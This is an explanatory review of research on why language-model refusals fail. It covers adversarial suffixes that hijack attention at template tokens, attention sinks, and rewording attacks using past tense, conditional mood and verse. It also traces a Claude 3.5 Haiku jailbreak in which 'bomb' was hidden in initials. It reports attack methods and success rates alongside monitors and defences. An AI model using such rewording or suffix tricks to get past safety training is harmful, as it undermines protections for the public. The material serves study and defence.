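If the decision depends too much on the template, one remedy is to repeat the check while the model is writing. Leong and colleagues found that harm detectors built from middle-layer activity at the template tokens also worked on the first 50 tokens of an answer. They used such a detector, a direction d, to monitor each new token. When the token's activation x matched d strongly enough, they added more of d to trigger a refusal:

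x → x + αd, if x·d > λ

Here λ is the threshold for detecting harm and α sets the strength of the correction.

| Model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

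The reductions are large, but the test was fairly favourable because the researchers had chosen the detector and its threshold using harmful answers obtained with PAIR and AmpleGCG, two of the three attacks in the table. The third, AIM, still fell to zero on Gemma, so the detector can work against an attack that wasn't used to choose it. The table doesn't measure over-refusal, the obvious risk of a monitor that adds a refusal signal whenever it is triggered. Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that it leaves the learned shortcut in place, because the model's weights don't change.

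Zhang and colleagues instead kept the check at the template tokens and inserted fresh copies of those tokens into the answer. The word for the assistant's role often gave the clearest signal of harm, while an ordinary line break gave a much weaker one. A simple classifier applied to the inserted tokens cut the average success rate of several prompt attacks, including suffix search and PAIR, from more than 50% to below 3%.

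The timing of the check made a large difference. Activity on harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt, but became easier to separate at inserted template tokens as the answer grew. The classifier also remained almost perfect on prefilled answers from the small DeepSeek model, even though that model often failed to refuse when Zhang and colleagues let it continue from the inserted tokens.

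### How a suffix reaches the template

Adversarial suffixes are usually strings of words, fragments and punctuation that make no sense to a person. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a compliant phrase.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the request's tokens are identical with or without the suffix. Any effect of the suffix must come through the tokens after it, which are the template tokens and then the answer.

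Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested which of these routes matters. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and combined each with 741 harmful instructions, for about 900,000 prompts. This let them compare suffixes by universality, the share of instructions on which a suffix works. Some suffixes were much more universal than others, although all came from the same kind of search. They checked their main findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

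The researchers first used attention knockout to prevent the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the previously successful attacks then failed, even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly. This direct attention is therefore rarely enough on its own for an attack to succeed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then copied the template activations from successful attacks into attempts that had failed, and most of those attempts then succeeded. Together with the knockout, this shows that the route through the template is necessary for nearly all of these attacks and that the activations there are usually sufficient. They call the mechanism shallow because it operates at the last few tokens before the answer.

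Recovery training doesn't stop every suffix, partly because the suffix alters the template activations before the answer begins, and every later token can attend to them. The knockout experiment does not separate the effect of these activations on the first word from their effect on the rest of the answer.

### Crowding out the request

To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At each template token, attention adds together contributions from all the earlier text. The score for one part of that text, such as the suffix, is based on a dot product:

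dominance = (contribution from that part) · (total contribution from all the text)

A part scores highly if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total. Attention weights alone don't measure this, because a token with a high weight may add only a small vector to the head's output.

Suppose that a template token receives only two numbers, the first of which records harm. The request supplies the vector (10, 0) and the suffix supplies (0, 10). With an ordinary suffix, attention is split equally:

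0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 10) = (5, 5)

The suffix's dominance is (0, 5) · (5, 5) = 25, and the request's is also 25. An adversarial suffix that attracts 70% of the attention changes the sum:

0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 10) = (3, 7)

Now the suffix's dominance is 49 and the request's is 9. If the network rescales each total to length 1, the harm number falls from 0.71 to 0.39. A model that refuses when this number is above 0.5 would refuse with the ordinary suffix and comply with the adversarial one. The adversarial suffix lowers the number only by drawing attention away from the request, since its own vector contains nothing about harm.

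In the real models, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes. Dominance also rose with universality, so the suffixes that worked on the most instructions tended to be the strongest "hijackers", Ben-Tov and colleagues' term for text that takes over the template tokens in this way. This makes sense if the suffixes work by crowding out the request. A suffix that disguised a particular kind of harm would work only on similar requests, while one that crowded out the request would be less sensitive to its subject.

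The correlation alone could have another cause. For example, a longer or more successful search could produce suffixes that are both dominant and universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues have better evidence from interventions, which show that attacks designed with hijacking in mind are more universal and that a defence that suppresses hijacking makes attacks less successful.

### Turning the suffix down

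The defence requires no retraining. *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's database of language-model vulnerabilities, describes how it works. While the model generates an answer, the defence ranks the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score, then shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size before the network rescales the total.

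In the two-number example, shrinking the adversarial suffix's contribution changes (3, 7) to (3, 0.7). After rescaling, the harm number is 0.97, so the model refuses. All the information about harm still comes from the request, and the defence only reduces how much the suffix obscures it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that this at least halved the attack's success, with minimal loss of ordinary performance. The defence doesn't distinguish a request from a suffix, so it shrinks the strongest contributions from every message, including harmless ones with no suffix. The small loss suggests that ordinary performance rarely depends on having those contributions at full strength.

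Halving an attack's success rate still leaves many attacks working, particularly if the attacker can try several suffixes. If the defence cut each suffix's success rate from 60% to 30%, three independent attempts with different suffixes would still have about a 66% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are probably not fully independent. An attacker with the model's weights could also search for a suffix that works with the defence switched on.

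Operators can also use the dominance score to detect adversarial prompts. According to Promptfoo, the operator finds the roughly 2% of attention heads on which harmless and adversarial prompts differ most, then blocks any new prompt that scores high on those heads. This can be done before the model writes anything, but it requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

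A 2026 conference paper, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, supports the importance of attention but explains the suffix's effect somewhat differently. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its meaning would justify. The first token of a text, punctuation marks and template tokens are often sinks. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Reducing the influence of these sinks cut attack success by up to 84%, and increasing it made attacks more successful.

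The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. At each layer, the sinks slightly shift the residual stream along that direction, and the shifts add up to a much weaker refusal signal. The suffix therefore suppresses refusal as well as taking attention from the request.

The toy example can include both effects. If the adversarial suffix supplies (−2, 10) in place of (0, 10), the total is

0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.7 × (−2, 10) = (1.6, 7)

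and the rescaled harm number falls further, from 0.39 to 0.22. Real suffixes may combine the two effects in different proportions. A defence that shrinks the suffix's contribution should help against either, since it removes both the competition for attention and the push against refusal.

Sinks also complicate Leong and colleagues' first observation, that heads shift towards the template on harmful requests. Template tokens are common sinks in any conversation, so some of those heads may have attended to them only because no other tokens were more useful. This doesn't affect the patching experiments, because they tested how the model used the information.

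### Unreadable to people, distinctive to the model

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper on jailbreaks found by gradient search, argues that suffixes that look like noise have an orderly effect on the network rather than confusing it arbitrarily. The jailbreaks were much further from the text the models normally process than prompts of very similar meaning were. They still changed the models' activity in a consistent way, and a method that used no labels could separate them from the comparison prompts. The researchers used this pattern to make models more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks without training them.

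Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied similar strings in contexts unrelated to safety. They used GCG to find garbled prompts that made a model produce much the same output as an ordinary prompt did. Across 17 models with up to 3 billion parameters, simple classifiers using only a few internal features distinguished the garbled prompts from the ordinary ones with high accuracy.

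The garbled prompts consisted largely of tokens that were rare in the training data. Removing tokens one at a time showed that a single token usually had an outsized effect on the output. That token was most often punctuation, which would fit a role for attention sinks, but ordinary prompts also depended heavily on punctuation. Melamed and colleagues expected the garbled prompts to depend more on their distinctive internal features, but setting those features to zero impaired both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. A feature that identifies an optimised prompt therefore may not be what makes it work.

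An operator could use such features to screen out unreadable suffixes, as with the dominance score, but this would not protect against readable attacks. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language, and they succeeded more often than AmpleGCG's suffixes on both models in Leong and colleagues' table.

### Larger models and other positions

Most of the evidence for hijacking comes from small models and from one method of suffix search, GCG. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Gemma2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. Promptfoo lists Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, among the other models they tested. The study of attention sinks adds several models and more than one search method. These results make it unlikely that hijacking is specific to Gemma2-2B, but a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.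 Leong and colleagues also caution that some aligned models may not have a serious template weakness, perhaps because their training included suitable counterexamples.

The adversarial string doesn't have to come at the end of the prompt either. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tested strings optimised for the beginning of the prompt and moved existing suffixes to other positions. Success rates changed noticeably, and allowing the position to vary raised them, including when the attacker built the string on one model and used it on another. The paper concludes that tests with the string in one fixed place overestimate a model's safety. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts per request, which a real attacker could also make.

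If the adversarial string comes before the request instead of after it, the request's tokens can attend to it, so the string can alter how the network processes the request before any information reaches the template. Shrinking the strongest contributions to the template tokens might not undo this, because the request's own contribution could already be distorted.

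## Sentence form as a cue: syntax, tense and verse

An attacker can keep the content of a harmful request and change its grammar or style, for example by turning a command into a question, putting it in the past tense or writing it as a poem. If a model refuses the original request but not the reworded one, it may have been using the request's form as evidence of its subject or danger.

A model could learn such a cue because different kinds of training text tend to contain different sentence forms. Shaib and colleagues use the term syntactic template for a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training data followed this template and most cookery questions followed another, a model could often identify the topic from the grammar alone.

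To find out whether a model does this, they compare five versions of a prompt:

- The exact version has the wording used in training, such as "Where is Paris located?"
- The synonym version keeps the template and the meaning but changes the words ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?").
- The antonym version keeps the template but breaks the meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?").
- The disfluent version fills the template with random words ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?").
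- The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the template ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?").

A model that relies on meaning should answer "France" only to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. If it relies on the template instead, it should also answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions, and do worse when a question about a country uses the grammatical template of another subject.

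### Teaching a model to rely on grammar

Shaib and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia facts, such as a city and its country or a person and their occupation, and gave each kind of fact its own template. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 Instruct on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models completed the pairs correctly. In-domain prompts used the same template for a kind of fact as in training, while cross-domain prompts used a template from another kind. The table gives in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy.

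| Model size | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% → 42% | 91% → 40% | 90% → 41% | 24% → 25% | 53% → 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% → 51% | 91% → 43% | 90% → 49% | 22% → 27% | 75% → 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% → 40% | 93% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 13% → 24% | 84% → 50% |

The models scored 41 to 54 percentage points lower on the exact wording when it was put into another subject's template, and the largest model's score dropped the most. Using antonyms to break the meaning barely lowered scores as long as the template stayed the same.

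The disfluent prompts don't fit this pattern. They have the same sequence of parts of speech as the others, but the models completed at most 27% of them correctly. It is therefore unusual for a model to answer "France" to a nonsense string, and the models must have needed some of the ordinary vocabulary as well as the grammar. The antonym results are also weaker than they look. In one antonym prompt, the two names "lack a superficial detachment", which nearly means that they are connected.

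Shaib and colleagues wrote every template as a neutral statement that two things are associated, so that the wording wouldn't give away the kind of fact. Apart from the name itself, the template was then the only cue to which fact was being asked for, so a model that used it was learning a real pattern in the data. The experiment shows that models, including larger ones, readily learn to link grammar with subject matter, but it can't show how often ordinary training creates such links.

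Shaib and colleagues tested finished models on FlanV2, a training collection that inserts data into fixed templates. When the models judged the sentiment of tweets, accuracy on the synonym versions fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. Its accuracy on a sentence-inference task fell only from 84% to 81%, which they interpret as memorisation of the examples.

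The inference is weak for the closed models, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that they were trained on FlanV2. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative for this reason. The method also has a problem. The researchers had no record of which templates went with which subjects in training, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. Any model sensitive to wording, for whatever reason, will tend to do worse on variants of prompts it has already failed. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on the tweets are all multiples of one eighth, to within rounding, which suggests very few prompts.

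### A template that nearly removed refusals

Shaib and colleagues then applied the idea to safety. The chain-of-thought part of the training data contains worked reasoning but no refusals, so a model might be less likely to refuse requests that use its grammar. They added a template from either the chain-of-thought data or mathematics data before or after each of 1,000 harmful requests. The table gives the share that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused.

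| Version of template | Chain-of-thought, before | Chain-of-thought, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

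The rest of the table doesn't support grammar as the explanation for the fall in refusals from 40% to 2.5%. If grammar were the cause, the synonym version, which has the same grammar as the exact one, should have lowered refusals nearly as much, and the paraphrase should have had little effect. Instead, the refusal rate was 35.7% with the synonym version and 34.9% with the paraphrase. Among the four chain-of-thought prefixes that share one template, the rate ranges from 2.5% to 35.7%.

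The mathematics templates fit the theory less well, since eight of the ten raised the refusal rate. The paper still says they reduced refusals, though to a lesser degree, and the summary row of its table marks increases of 8.2 and 25.3 points with downward arrows.

The template's exact wording may explain the result instead, because OLMo-2 had seen that wording in training. The chain-of-thought template may also change the task, since it instructs the model to do something with the text that follows, and the harmful request becomes material for a different exercise. A model that carries out the exercise has not refused, but it may not have given a harmful answer either. Shaib and colleagues print several plainly harmful replies, but the table covers only refusals. Testing prefixes that give the same instruction in different grammar, and others that use the same grammar without giving an instruction,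 would separate these explanations.

### Requests in the past tense

People have also found attacks on sentence form without looking inside a model or at its training data. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, in the way that "Explain how to bake bread" might become "How did people bake bread?" They made 20 attempts at each request, with a fresh rewriting each time, and counted a success if the judge classed any of the 20 answers as harmful. Ten models from 2024 or earlier gave these results:

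| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
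| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |

Allowing twenty attempts per request inflates the success rates, but repetition can't be the main explanation for GPT-4o, where a single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests. R2D2 was the most vulnerable model, even though its developers had trained it specifically against adversarial suffixes.

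Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that refusal training contained too few past-tense examples, and they tested a fix on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When the refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the share of harmless lookalike requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests, and at 30% it refused 61%. The test requests were new but also in the past tense, so the results don't show whether the fix would work on other forms. The same limit applied when McCoy and colleagues added training data for BERT.

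Someone who asks how people used to do something may want history, and a general account would satisfy them, so treating such questions as less dangerous is reasonable most of the time. The judges' disagreement also suggests that some of the answers had lost detail. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 88% according to the GPT-4 judge but 65% according to the Llama-3 70B judge, which was instructed to count only answers that gave specific details. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the o1 models' answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker.

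Later work has extended the attack but has not settled why it works. *PAST2HARM* (2026) applies it to multimodal models, and its rewriting instructions allow historical framing as well as a change of tense.

### Separating the form from the request

To show that form causes the failure, an experiment has to rule out ambiguity and lost detail. People who don't know the purpose of the test should agree that both versions of a request ask for the same thing in the same detail. A model with no safety training should give harmful answers to both equally often, since otherwise one version may be easier to answer harmfully. Both versions should get the same number of tries, and the same judge should score the answers against the original request. If form is the cue, changing only the form of the safety examples in training should change which requests get through.

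Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Mood Matters*. They point out that the past-tense attack both turns a command into a question and moves it from the present to the past. They had a model rewrite the same 100 requests in seven other forms and checked samples by hand. The forms were questions in the present, past and future tense, a passive question, an indirect statement, a hypothetical conditional and an abstract noun phrase. Sixteen open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from late 2025, each answered every version ten times. WildGuard, a guard model, classified the answers and matched human labels on 91.7% of a sample.

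Changing a command to a question raised the success rate, and the past tense raised it further. The conditional was the most effective form on every model, beating the plain command by margins that ranged from 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 on Apertus 8B. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger gap. Recovery training, which helps a lot against prefilling, hardly helped here. In Gemma-2 9B it narrowed the gap only from 25 to 19 points, as one would expect if a wrong cue and a shallow safeguard are separate faults.

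Klerings and colleagues ran the most informative test, a training experiment. They first counted the forms of user prompts in three open collections of training data and found that 59% to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and training stage. They then fine-tuned three copies of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same general data. One copy got no safety examples, one got safety examples phrased as commands, and one got safety examples in mixed forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries.

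| Form of request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The model with no safety examples gave harmful answers to 38% of the commands and 90% of the conditionals. Much of the gap therefore existed before safety training could have taught the model a cue. Some of it may come from pretraining or from the general data, but a hypothetical question may also be easier to answer in a way a judge will count as harmful. Most studies compare success rates between forms, which mixes this difference with the effect of safety training.

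Reading across the rows avoids that problem. Safety examples phrased as commands fully protected the model against harmful commands but reduced harmful answers to conditionals by only 5 points, while mixed examples reduced them by 82 points. The form of the safety examples determined which requests the model learned to refuse, and this is the best evidence so far that form acts as a cue.

The repair made the model worse on plain commands. It failed on 23% of them, whereas the model trained only on commands had failed on none. Klerings and colleagues report that the repair cut the worst-case failure rate from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for the conditional, and the repaired model's worst case is plain commands. They suggest that the mixed set contained too few commands to outweigh the general data, which consists mostly of commands that the model should obey. Results on standard tests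 of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following changed little, but the comparison doesn't include over-refusal.

### The grammar signal inside the model

Klerings and colleagues also looked for the cue inside the models. They trained a probe on commands, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in all eight forms, so they concluded that the models still detected the harm. This would agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models have separate signals for harm and refusal. But the probe was only about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is weak evidence that the models detected harm equally well in every form.

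They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active on any one text. In Gemma-2 2B, they found a feature that an automatic system had labelled as imperative verbs and commands. Adding this feature to the model's internal activity on harmful requests in the other forms made it refuse all 97 it had previously answered. Adding random features at the same strength made it refuse 18% of them on average. The command feature also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless lookalikes it had answered.

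The 100% figure is less impressive than it seems, because Klerings and colleagues selected the feature partly for its ability to strengthen the refusal signal and chose a strength that pushed the signal past the usual level for refusals. The random features had no such advantage. A fairer comparison would use features that strengthen the refusal signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar.

In the more demanding test, which removed the feature from harmful commands, the model stopped refusing 23% of them and gave a harmful answer to only 8%. Without any intervention, the same model refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals. Klerings and colleagues describe the command form and the harm as each adding to the refusal signal, so that enough harm can trigger a refusal without the command form. This fits the results better than their other description of the syntactic cue as necessary but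 not sufficient for refusal.

### Requests in verse

Rewriting a request as a poem changes much more than its grammar. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. A panel of three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The average attack success rate was 62%. It was 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10% on GPT-5 and zero on GPT-5 nano.

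Bisconti and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% for the prose prompts to 43.1% for the poems. The rate for DeepSeek's models went from 9.9% to 72.0% and for Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%, while OpenAI's went from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. The effect was not universal, although the paper's title describes it that way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the prose prompts and 0.6% of the poems. Under their rules, the judges counted cooperative engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, a looser standard than requiring specific harmful detail.

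Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted the handwritten poems better than the larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand what a metaphorical request means. If so, a low attack success rate on poems is not always a sign of good safety training. The researchers did not test a fix, and they acknowledge that they had not isolated which part of the poetic style made the attacks succeed.

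Members of the same team tried to isolate the effect of verse on one open model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse. The researchers then added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts. Removing rhyme from the poems restored only 5 refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 refusals into harmful answers, but in all 7 cases the researchers had to replace an explicit harmful word with a milder one to make the rhyme. When they moved the explicit words from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed consistently. Much of the effect of verse may therefore come from the loss of trigger words.

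The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them under instructions to mask the original request. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of verse.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also trained classifiers on Qwen's attention patterns. The classifiers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy but predicted whether an answer would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model recognises the format but fails to connect it with the harm. The 98.5% figure may partly reflect length, because the average attention weight per word falls as a prompt gets longer. The test also left out the feed-forward blocks, which might contain a stronger signal of the outcome. A better experiment would compare poems with prose of the same length and the same explicit words, both written without any instruction to disguise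 the request.

### Newer models

Rewriting still worked on many models in 2026. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani et al., 2026) extended the poetry work to a wider set of literary and scholarly styles and tested 31 frontier models. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 65.0%, depending on the method. Some methods also hide the goal of the request, so, as with the poems, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from style alone.

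The strongest models seem much harder to fool this way. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises almost never worked. If verse and the past tense behave like other fixed disguises, they would rarely work on these models either, but this is an inference, not a measured result. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adapting, which can try new sentence forms along with many other changes.

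## A hidden word traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Comparing answers to reworded requests can show that wording matters, but it doesn't show the steps the network takes from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces those steps for a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a short phrase. It told the model to put the letters together, explain how to make one and answer immediately. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of partial instructions and then declined to go into detail. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word. The disguise only delayed the refusal, and the researchers wanted to know why the model refused when it did.

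### How an attribution graph works

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. The second network's units are features like those from Klerings and colleagues' sparse autoencoder, and many respond to something a person can name, such as explosives or the start of a new sentence. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

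A sparse autoencoder only describes a model's activity at one point. The network used here, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the computation itself. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the activity of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the block's output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features at once.

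Substituting the features for the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the real model's run and add an error node wherever the imitation falls short, so that the output matches exactly. Once attention is fixed, a feature's input is just a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph:

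edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph consists of these edges and the nodes they connect, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Software removes the least influential nodes, and the researchers group related features by hand.

Suppose a "making a bomb" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 4, and that "make" and "bomb" each contribute 3. Together they activate it, but neither is enough alone. If no attention head brings information about "make" to the position of "bomb", the input stays at 3 and the feature stays off, even though both words are in the text.

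The graph describes the replacement model, so its account of the real model is only a hypothesis. The researchers test it by changing the strength of features inside Haiku. In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Haiku normally refuses to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. When the researchers suppressed the features for that specific danger, it wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed the more general "harmful request" features, it wrote a safety warning instead, because it still had the information about the gas.

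### From initials to a recognised request

When asked directly about making a bomb, Haiku combined "bomb" and "make" into features representing bomb-making. These in turn activated features for dangerous requests and then features for refusal, which led Haiku to begin its response with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

The disguised prompt did not start this chain, because Haiku had no internal representation of the whole word before writing it and so could not recognise it as dangerous. According to the graph, each word of the phrase separately promoted its own initial, and the letters were combined only in the scores for the next token. Haiku also had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the word with an extra or incorrect letter, which fits this account.

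Haiku still did not refuse after writing the word. Features for explosives and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb were not. The next few words came mainly from copying the prompt and following ordinary grammar. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request.

Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku's attention heads had failed to connect the topic with the request. They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at the word Haiku had just written, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. The probability of "I" as the next word rose to 85%, and Haiku refused immediately. Activating a general "bomb" feature, even at fifty times its strength, raised that probability only to 6%. This is good evidence that the combination of topic and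 request matters, not just the topic, although tenfold activation can't show how strong the signal would normally need to be.

Haiku refused a related prompt for a different reason. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failed jailbreak in which the letters of "bomb" were separated by spaces. Haiku refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the verb "make" had little influence. The researchers therefore predicted that Haiku would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect". It did refuse this harmless request, and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It answered the same question when "bomb" was spelled normally or hidden in initials.

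The spaced letters made Haiku refuse whether or not the request was harmful, which is a much clearer shortcut than anything in the successful jailbreak. The researchers speculated that the spelling resembled jailbreaks from Haiku's training, but they found no feature for disguised text to support this. Error nodes supplied much of the input to the "harmful request" features, so they could not identify the cause.

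### Waiting for the end of the sentence

The danger-related features that had been missing became active once Haiku had restated the request in its own words. By the end of the opening phrase "To make a bomb", they were at about 80% of their strength on the direct request, but the probability of starting a refusal with "I" was only about 5%.

After the next word, about 30% of Haiku's possible continuations still avoided giving instructions, for instance by turning the sentence into a statement that it would not provide them. Once Haiku had named the first ingredient, the probability of continuing the list was above 99% at every step the researchers checked, and it refused only when it started a new sentence.

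Features that respond to the start of a new sentence were active at that point. The researchers set these features to zero twice, first holding Haiku's attention weights fixed and then letting them change.

| Intervention at the end of the first sentence | Most likely next word | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|
| None | "However" (59%) | Refused |
| New-sentence features off, attention fixed | "I" (81%) | Refused more directly |
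| New-sentence features off, attention free to change | "then" (98%) | Continued the instructions |

When attention was held fixed, the features affected only how Haiku phrased its refusal. One group of refusal features promoted "I" and suppressed "However", so removing the new-sentence signal produced the blunter refusal beginning with "I". When attention was free to change, removing the same signal prevented the refusal altogether. The sentence boundary therefore matters mainly because it changes which earlier text Haiku attends to, and the graph does not explain how. In an example with no sentence boundaries in the answer, Haiku continued without refusing.

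The evidence for a pull towards coherent text within the sentence is less direct. It comes from the word probabilities and from graphs that show the influence of grammar and copying, not from switching off grammar features midway through the instructions. The failed jailbreak provides some support from the opposite case, in which Haiku had already begun a refusal. Completing that sentence required something objectionable, so Haiku wrote "creating explosives" although the user had asked about detecting them. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead.

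### A shortcut or a useful habit

Haiku recognised the request late, then continued even after recognising it. These two failures fit a distinction by Wei and colleagues, which Ball and colleagues cite. Some jailbreaks succeed because safety training does not generalise to inputs the model can otherwise handle, and others because the model's objectives conflict. Haiku could decode the initials but did not apply its safety training to the result in time. Its tendency to write coherent text then competed with its tendency to refuse.

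The model recognized the request too late because it was slow to combine "make" and "bomb". This doesn't look like reliance on a bad cue. A detector that needs both words is better than one that reacts to "bomb" alone, because it lets people ask about bomb detection.

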